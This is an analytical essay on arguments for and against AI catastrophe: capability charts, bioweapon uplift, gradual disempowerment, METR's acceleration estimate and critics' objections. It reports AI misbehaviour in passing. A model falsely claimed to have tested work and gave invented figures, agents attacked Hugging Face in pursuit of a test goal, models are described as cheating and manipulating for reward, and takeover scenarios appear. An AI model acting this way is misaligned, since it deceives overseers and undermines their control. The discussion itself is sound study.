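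AI has a much larger effect on tasks that people do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

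The added risk depends heavily on which figure applies. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a weapon, half of them have access to a model, each has a 1 per cent chance of success without it, and defences fail half the time. We should then expect one extra attack in about 95 years if AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, or one in about 13 years if it multiplies it by 4.16. The first four numbers are invented, and neither multiplier comes from a whole attack. No public laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by late November, so nobody can say which multiplier is closer to the truth.

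### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. They may therefore be better people to study. Anthropic has a separate threshold for each group.

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with, say, a science degree to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.
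- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, although the company couldn't be sure it had. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible, because a model can help specialists work faster without being able to replace them. But a team that already has its specialist doesn't need a replacement, so a model below CB-2 could still determine whether that team succeeds.

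The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialists came from an exercise with a peaceful purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of generalists outscored all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

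However, reviewers rarely saw a new idea from the model, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In another exercise, five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before the release, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

A second round showed that results from six teams can't establish much. For its September system card, Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1, a modestly more capable model. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Biology reviewers who had tested both models rated the newer one's help no higher than the older one's. Higher general capability brought no visible gain in uplift, and Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2.

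Anthropic can do most to prevent harm by controlling who has access to its models. The public version, Fable 5, passes requests for advanced biology to a weaker model, and only vetted partners may use Mythos 5. But Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the capabilities without these safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. It saw no sign that such states were making this a priority. Overall, it rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

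The argument that people will use AI to cause mass harm has better evidence about aims than the argument that AI itself will be hostile, because people have tried to kill on a large scale before. It has no better evidence that AI would give attackers enough help or that defences would fail. Hacking is still the field where tests come closest to a complete attack. A biological attack could cause mass death, but like a successful hack, it would usually fall well short of giving the attackers lasting control.

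### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without a hostile machine, a criminal or a sudden leap in capability. Societies serve their members partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work and the decisions, those who run companies and states will have less reason to care what everyone else wants. A general strike is a serious threat where people do nearly all the work, but a government could outlast one if they did only 5 per cent of it.

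Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work, and make most decisions, more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and governments hand the work over, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. Ordinary people's influence depends largely on others' need for their labour and judgement.
4. Votes, property and law don't preserve that influence once the need has gone.
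5. The loss is severe, and people can't reverse it.

A capability curve supports part of the first step. The second is about adoption, which has often been slow, and the last three are about politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. Even perfectly obedient models could displace workers. The paper classes the danger as unintentional, and its remedies mainly concern how societies introduce AI and provide for people's needs.

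The third and fourth steps are the easiest to attack. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway's government draws a large income from oil, and Norwegians have kept their votes. A country could also give its citizens shares in the machines. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners rely on younger people who work and expect to grow old, and that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Nearly everyone in a society has never become economically unnecessary, so the evidence on both sides about whether its institutions would survive is mostly analogy.

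*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for missing mechanisms, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human society declines. That assumption needs explaining, because chip factories and power stations depend on skilled people and political order, and impoverished customers buy fewer AI services. A decline bad enough to disempower everyone might also stop the technology that was causing it. The objection is weaker if machines have already taken over the factories and trade mostly with one another, but then anyone defending the scenario has to explain how machines reached that position before the decline set in.

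A slow process also gives people time to notice and object, though Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most predictions of AI catastrophe, doubt that people will always use that time. They take seriously what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, the slow erosion of a society's resilience. Their example is chatbots that use news reports to answer questions but send few readers to the newspapers. People get used to this kind of erosion. It could make a society worse at governing itself without bringing it close to the permanent loss of control in the fifth step, for which there is much less evidence.

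### Unreliable systems in charge

An AI system can also do great harm by being bad at a job that matters. A columnist on the technology site ITWeb, who is sceptical about superintelligence, argues that giving an unreliable system access, authority and too little oversight can be enough to cause harm. The columnist complains that people who call such a system "rogue" forget who gave it its permissions. This argument replaces the premise about misaligned aims with three others: the system makes serious mistakes, people give it power over something important, and nobody catches the mistakes in time.

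Skilled systems still make mistakes. In its June system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 reporting that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and claiming to have tested work from end to end when it had not. Chemists who reviewed the model found that it gave invented quantities with the same confidence as real ones. They could tell them apart only by working out the answer again, which removes much of the benefit of asking the model.

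Rising capability can reduce or increase this danger, because better systems usually make fewer mistakes per decision, but people then trust them with more decisions. If a company cuts a system's error rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and raises its workload from 1,000 decisions a day to 10,000, daily errors rise from 20 to 50. The company may also stop checking the system's decisions because the last few hundred were fine.

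For most uses of AI, harm without misaligned aims is an ordinary accident, which courts, insurers and regulators already deal with. The exception is when many institutions rely on the same system, because they can all fail at once. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has its own software, with an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all of them fail that day is 1 in 10^200. If they all use one system with the same failure rate, the chance is 1 in 100.

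A faulty system without misaligned aims has no reason to resist repair, unlike the power-seeking systems Carlsmith describes. Its failure could conceivably cause a trillion dollars of damage, but it is much harder to explain how it would permanently disempower humanity. Recovery would be slowest at institutions that had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work without the system.

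## How people who warn get from the curve to the danger

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually have views about what AI systems will aim at and whether anyone could stop them, but they don't always state those views next to the chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* describes a METR researcher who, after the group released its chart, wrote to his old college friends that he was now very confident that things would be "totally insane and chaotic". From that sentence alone, his friends couldn't tell whether he expected mass unemployment, a war or human extinction, or what he thought would cause it.

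It would be unfair to dismiss a warning because one sentence omits a premise its author has defended elsewhere. The warnings of November 2026 are a good place to look for the missing premises, because many of them were reactions to the same number.

### One number from inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that they reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their central estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

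The interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on the method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

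The finding applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. According to Infobae, METR gives this as one reason its figure may exaggerate the real improvement. Another is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, in which case an ordinary pace afterwards would look like acceleration. But the figure could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up that research further.

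METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, which on the simplest reading is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed doesn't carry over to the whole company. The developers on GitHub likewise wrote far more code with AI without a matching rise in releases.

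METR's report originally ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. With so much missing, METR's independence matters more. Mother Jones reports that one author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer and takes no money from AI companies, but neither fact lets an outsider check the calculation.

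Other evidence is mixed. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But OpenAI later studied its own progress using a similar measure and found only a small increase in pace. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's published data. OpenAI's researchers did find AI very useful, and many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

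Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, or it may have started from an unusually low base, as METR suspects. A low base would fit both results without any great difference between the companies today. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the report he promised "in the coming weeks" will also contain Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. That would help outsiders decide between these explanations only if it included some of the evidence METR had to leave out.

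### How a doubling becomes superintelligence

METR's number is about present speed. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives us superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own model, shows how a doubling could lead so far so soon. Call two years of progress at the old pace a block. Anthropic has just completed one block in about a year. Suppose that completing each block multiplies the pace by r. The next block takes 1/r years, the one after that takes 1/r², and so on. Even an infinite number of blocks would take only

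1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1/(r − 1) years.

The total is one year if r is 2, two years if r is 1.5, and five years if r is 1.2. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at twice the old speed forever and there is no explosion. Real progress would run into some limit long before infinity, so the formula is only useful for showing how strongly the result depends on r.

We can't determine r from the 1.9 figure. METR has observed only one doubling, and if something other than AI caused much of it, r could be well below 2. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident that it has found them all. It is therefore fair for Cotra to call the extrapolation "naive", though it could still turn out to be right.

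The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tried several ways of extrapolating and also concluded that progress would soon be much faster. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system able to take over AI research, in about 2030. After reading METR's report, he moved his median estimate to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes the group's forecast of a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4 per cent.

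These forecasters were right to revise their forecast when something happened that they had thought very unlikely. But that forecast was about capability, and they needed other premises to predict disaster.

### Able to win a conflict

Cotra next turns to power. Mother Jones quotes her as expecting that the systems produced by this feedback loop would be able to develop new weapons very quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". If she is right, systems with high scores would also have power in the world. But this passage gives no reason why there would be a conflict.

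Cotra had offered an answer in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that a system trained on human ratings would learn to please its raters, as the customer-service system does, and that once it was powerful enough, it could get higher ratings by seizing control of them than by continuing to please the raters. Her 2026 warning is therefore more complete than the quotation suggests. But METR's number gives people who doubted the 2022 argument no new reason to accept it.

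Kokotajlo said the report made him "scared, sad, and angry" because the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Two months earlier, he had explained why that would be bad. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a post in which he says that AI companies can't align or control their present systems, and that future ones will be much smarter and harder to understand. If the companies do manage to align or control them, he adds, a tiny group of people will command superintelligences.

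According to the argument, either the machines end up in control or their owners do. It is harder to answer than a warning about misalignment alone, because solving alignment isn't enough. Both halves are open to question, though. The Hugging Face attack supports the first half, but METR found in its *Frontier Risk Report* that companies determined to shut down a large group of rogue agents could have done so, at least in early 2026. The second half requires the political premise that courts, governments and rival companies would fail to make the owners share their power.

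Lifland instead feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange about what this means, in which an OpenAI employee known as roon complains that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment. A reader could agree with Lifland's sentence without accepting either meaning. Mowshowitz distinguishes more carefully between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until people can no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead.

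In his post about METR's report, Mowshowitz takes only a few sentences to go from the pace of research to the probable death of everyone. The premise connecting the two appears only in a section heading, which alludes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that heading, he claims only that we shouldn't let anyone build superintelligence if the book is right, but his prediction requires the book, or something close to it, to be right.

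Mowshowitz gives further reasons in other posts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. In *AI #197*, he adds that we have no reason to think we could align such a system, and that even if we did align it, there would be strong pressure to hand control to it. But we might survive without a plan if superintelligence is usually harmless rather than deadly by default, so the prediction still depends on the argument about what training produces.

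Rodriguez connects pace to danger more directly, with the premise that when each model helps to build the next, each round leaves less time to verify that the latest model is safe before it starts work on its successor. Suppose a proper check takes eight weeks. If a new model arrives every 16 weeks, the company finishes with eight weeks to spare, but if one arrives every four weeks, two successors will exist by the time it finishes. This assumes that checking doesn't get faster too. If AI cut the time between models from 16 weeks to eight and the time for a check from eight weeks to four, the company would still finish each check before the next model arrived. Researchers could measure whether evaluation methods are speeding up along with research.

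### Where the bad aims come from

The book Mowshowitz refers to, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses capability curves very little. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go.

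Their case rests mainly on how AI systems are trained. Developers don't understand what training produces inside these systems, which end up with drives that only roughly match what was rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it was a source of energy, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superintelligence whose drives differed this much from its developers' intentions would use the Earth's matter and energy for other things than keeping us alive. And because it could defeat us, we wouldn't get a second attempt at building it correctly.

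This argument is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with something like today's methods, so it could be right even if progress stopped tomorrow. A steeper curve only makes it more urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares spell out more of their reasoning than most people who warn, but it is less clear that their premises justify near-certainty. Developers can test a system and retrain it, whereas human desires evolved without anyone inspecting and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can learn from failures only while systems are too weak to kill everyone, and that the lessons may not carry over to the first system that can. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but a much weaker reason to be almost certain that they will fail.

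The forecasts in *AI 2027* (2025) depend much more on curves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, summarises the plot, in which AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, become good enough at programming in 2027 to accelerate AI research, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. *AI 2027* bases these dates partly on METR's time-horizon chart.

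They treated the aims of the systems as a separate problem, and published a supplement about it alongside their forecasts of computing power and timelines. The supplement considers several possibilities for what an advanced system might want:

- what its developers wrote down
- what they actually meant
- a distorted version of either
- reward or high scores in training
- things that tended to help it during training, such as knowledge or resources
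- something else, or a mixture

AI 2027 considers several possibilities for the goals an advanced AI might develop, and the authors say they are very uncertain which is right. They had to choose one for the scenario, so its crucial system, Agent-4, likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats safety rules much as a businessman might treat regulations he dislikes. The choice is plausible, but a reader who remembers the story may forget that it was one possibility among several.

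In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the capability curve does not by itself determine whether humanity survives. In late 2027, the company in the story discovers evidence that its AI system Agent-4 is misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on, and Agent-4's successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of humans keeps control. The capability curve is identical in both versions up to the split. The outcome depends on a committee's decision and on whether the new safety methods work.

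*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) may be the fullest recent argument for danger from current evidence. Paul Christiano helped invent training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In three lectures he argued that AI will soon automate AI research, and that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

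His argument also includes a premise about control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the companies' security is too weak for them to stop safely halfway. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone might well steal it or the methods used to build it. He also doubts that the people assessing the risks would notice in time that things were going wrong.

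Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Patel, who interviewed him, says he also gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If both figures applied to the same systems, the risk from anything built in that year would be

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

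New evidence of rapid progress could raise the first number to at most 1, which would bring the risk to one half. Only evidence about aims and control could justify changing the second number.

He compares the Hugging Face attack to an AI takeover attempt and finds that the two would follow almost the same course. He says the main things the agents lacked were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. The similarity is a good reason to worry about what agents can now do together. But those two things distinguish a bid for power from an overeager attempt to pass a test. The claim that later systems will have them depends on how training shapes a system's aims as it becomes more capable, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

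### Warnings that claim less

Someone who wants governments to act doesn't need to show that catastrophe is likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts documented rapidly rising scores but judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this. They treated a system's disposition to use dangerous capabilities, and the setting in which people deploy it, as separate questions. They also acknowledged that specialists disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

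This warning leaves fewer gaps for the reader to fill than the others, partly because its conclusion is much weaker. The experts also pointed out that models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. That is a reason for better testing even if no system has a harmful aim. Their judgement about capability now needs updating most, because they made it before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

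Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He based his argument on the speed of research inside AI companies, where, he wrote, recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". KSL quotes him asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, the industry coordinate its pace and countries cooperate.

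This argument depends on the premise that safeguards for controlling AI are improving too slowly, but it doesn't require AI systems to be hostile. A person who thinks a takeover has a 1 in 100 chance could accept the argument, as long as the delay would do little harm compared with the possible loss. They would also have to believe that people would use the extra time well. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time before a given capability arrives, but the extra time doesn't help a safety programme that nobody funds.

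The essay also shows why a warning about speed can be difficult to act on alone. METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei published it, and found the company progressing at about twice its old pace. Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together, and a company that stopped by itself could lose its place to a less careful one, so Anthropic's pace doesn't necessarily contradict his warning, though it may look hypocritical. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since written a sequel setting out five things AI legislation should include, along with steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

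### What changes people's minds

METR's report persuaded some people. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland, who called it the biggest single influence on his group's new forecasts. Mother Jones reports that people who once expected rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now expect it in the next few years, and that some former sceptics have partly changed their views. These people mostly changed their minds about when dangerous systems might arrive, and many of them already believed that such systems would be dangerous.

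In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, two politicians relied on expert testimony and left the technical argument to the experts. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with Claude's help, though nobody had yet verified the proof. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

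It is reasonable for a politician to defer to experts, but counting alarmed experts can mislead if they all have the same evidence. Suppose ten experts each make an independent discovery that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Together, these discoveries multiply the odds of danger by 2^10, or 1,024. If the ten have instead all read one report that is as strong as one of those discoveries, the odds only double. Many of the warnings in November came from people who had read METR's report, most of whom read it without its most important evidence. Their social circle is also small. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married to each other. They may all still be right, and some had argued for years that AI would be dangerous, but their simultaneous alarm is weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be.

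We can't tell from these reactions which kind of warning is most persuasive, because the Hugging Face attack, METR's report and the claimed proof all came within a few months, and many people heard about all three. To compare them directly, researchers would randomly assign people to see a capability trend, a demonstration of misbehaviour or an argument about goals, and then measure how their views changed. They would have to ask about each step of the argument separately, because a chart could make someone more worried about AI without changing what they think AI systems will want. In that case, the warning would have persuaded that person only because they had supplied the missing premise themselves.

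## How critics use the gap

When a warning about AI goes from a capability chart to a catastrophe without explaining the steps between, critics may ask for those steps or conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Some articles do both. Critics also argue that machines have no desires, that the charts are flawed, and that the people giving the warnings have something to sell. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

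### Asking for the missing premise

When the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Arvind Narayanan in July 2026, they discussed technology leaders who predict mass unemployment, the end of money or threats to humanity "just because numbers are going up on the charts they're looking at". Narayanan says these are valid things to worry about, and he is glad that people are researching them. But he objects to inferring these outcomes from rising charts, because many things have to happen between a rise in capability and its effects on the world.

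This is a fair criticism of anyone whose whole argument is a chart. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices called for extreme action without evidence that would justify it. But the criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hardly use charts, or to Carlsmith, who states his other premises and assigns a probability to each. A critic of their arguments has to say which premise is wrong.

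The September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire essay *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* illustrates the demand for evidence with a story from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would not release energy faster than the air lost it, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. The essay calls for the same discipline with claims like Amodei's that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers.

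Amodei's claim is specific enough to examine in this way. Researchers can ask how many computers the agents could infect, how quickly defenders could clean them, and whether the agents would try. However, they can't settle it as Bethe settled his question, because nobody has a theory that would let them calculate what a trained AI system will aim at. Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* explains that Edward Teller, the physicist who raised the fear, had in mind a particular reaction between particular nuclei. Bethe could therefore check Teller's assumptions, and he found that hot air always loses more energy through radiation than it gains from fusion.

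The comparison is also awkward for the essay because it suggests a different burden of proof. The physicists satisfied themselves that the bomb wouldn't ignite the air before they set it off. A similar rule for AI would require developers to make a safety case before they built a dangerous system, whereas the essay's title calls for extraordinary evidence from the people who warn of danger.

Getting that calculation right did not make later tests safe. According to Diario Las Américas, the designers of a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had treated one form of lithium as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died months later.

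The essay also objects that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a similar objection by comparing warnings about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. This objection works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad. But if the loss is enormous yet finite, its probability still matters, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent is far too high to dismiss on these grounds.

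### From a bad argument to a false conclusion

Showing that an argument for catastrophe has a gap doesn't show that there will be no catastrophe. Yet Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says of the event in his title, "It is not coming." That forecast needs its own premises about what AI systems will aim at and whether people will control them.

In the online magazine Persuasion, a writer who has worked with computers since the early days of programming argues at greater length that "doomers" rely on several claims, each mostly or entirely false. One is that we can measure intelligence objectively and compare machines with people. Another is that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves without limit. The writer concludes that anyone who combines these claims is creating a terrifying fantasy.

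But the danger doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence or on unlimited self-improvement. Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system requires it to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, not at every task, and none of his six premises mentions unlimited self-improvement. The critic is right that nearly all processes of improvement level off, but AI self-improvement could level off well above human ability.

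There is a better way to defend the inference. If clever people have searched for a sound argument for years without finding one, their failure is some evidence that none exists. Suppose we give danger a 10 per cent chance, and think that if the danger were real, someone would have had an even chance of finding a sound argument by now. If nobody has, the probability of danger falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053.

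The failure to find a better argument for danger roughly halves the risk, which is far from eliminating it. The failure also has to be real, and refuting the weakest version of an argument doesn't show that everyone who looked for a better one has failed.

The Persuasion piece also argues that the claim becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". An AI system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine. This is a good reason not to ban AI without counting the benefits, but a technology can have both large benefits and large dangers. People would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to billions of others, whereas the virus would spread by itself.

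Critics can reject a claim without asserting its opposite. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and Big Technology, in *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, object to the percentages that AI researchers attach to extinction. But Big Technology adds that dismissing the researchers' fears completely would be unwise.

### Machines that want nothing

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive and has no goals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't automatically come with intelligence. In 2026, a writer in *Persuasion* called it preposterous to think that AI systems would spontaneously develop goals and decide to exterminate us.

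"Wanting" can mean feeling a desire, or having the drives for status and survival that humans evolved. It can also mean only that something keeps steering towards a result despite obstacles. A heat-seeking missile wants to hit an aircraft only in this last sense, but it is still dangerous to the pilot.

The argument for catastrophe also needs only the last sense. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even though it doesn't fear death. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The magic ruined him by doing what he had asked, with no ill will involved.

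According to Big Technology, hundreds of agents coordinated "in pursuit of a testing goal" in the Hugging Face attack. Whether the agents felt anything made no difference to the company they attacked. AI can also do harm without being alive, as computer worms do.

LeCun's version of the argument is stronger than Andreessen's. If AI systems have no evolved rivalry with us, we lose one reason to expect them to seek power. Anyone who still expects it must rely on instrumental convergence, which, as Gallow showed, depends heavily on the systems' goals. The critic's best claim is therefore that current training methods won't produce systems that pursue far-reaching goals against human resistance. That may be true, but we would have to learn it from experiments on trained systems rather than from the biology of apes.

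Even a machine with no goals could be dangerous, because a person could supply the goal or put the machine in charge of something it can't handle. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing systems are already capable enough to do so. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, shares the concern. His *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Kenneth Payne in which several models in simulated nuclear crises reportedly used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of cases.

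A simulation doesn't show what a government would allow a model to do, or how the model would behave if the missiles were real. But Marcus is worried about AI being unreliable, so a disappointing capability curve wouldn't reassure him, and he can consistently think that AI is overrated and that it could start a war.

### Attacking the chart

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, many people online panicked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus tried to calm them by pointing out that the chart covers software tasks and counts a model as successful at a 50 per cent pass rate, which is a weak measure of reliability. Some people thought Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that the tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80 or 95 per cent success.

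He also thinks that much of the recent progress comes from adding conventional software to language models, such as tools that run and check code. This matters for forecasting because, as one of his readers observed, the gains might stop once developers have added all the useful tools. It matters less for danger, because a company that loses its data to an AI agent suffers the same harm however much of the work the language model did by itself.

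His best-known objection is the "trillion pound baby". A baby may double its weight in four months, but if a seven-pound baby kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at about age 12. Exponential growth in AI will also stop at some point, perhaps because of shortages of energy or chips, or because methods that work for programming fail in other fields.

The analogy is a good warning against extending the line forever, but we know that babies stop growing because we have seen adults, and we don't know where AI systems will level off. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires only seven more doublings, or about four years at the rate METR first reported. Someone who expects the growth to stop before then needs evidence that one of these limits will take effect that soon.

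Later results have weakened one part of his case. In May he could say that Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch AI's broader index. By November, Fable 5.2 was above that trend, and METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was almost twice as fast as before. Other parts are easy to test. For example, he expected Mythos to complete less than 20 per cent, and perhaps less than 10 per cent, of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online work an AI system can do.

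Some technical criticisms are wrong. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis and as a steepening curve on an ordinary one. The reader who made the point about tools had this backwards, claiming that a logarithmic axis makes steady gains look exponential.

Nathan Witkin's criticism of the chart, in Transformer, is more thorough. He focuses on how METR measured the time that people take:

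- METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had about three successful attempts per task.
- It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, so most had a financial reason to work slowly.
- On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the paid testers.

Witkin also estimates that nearly two thirds of the main set's tasks carry some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training. On the messier half of the tasks in METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers or endanger humanity.

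METR's engineers already knew the code, while the testers and the models were new to it. The testers' times may therefore be a fair measure of how hard the tasks were for a newcomer, but they are a poor measure of how easily a model could replace an experienced employee. The 30 per cent figure comes from models that are now well over a year old.

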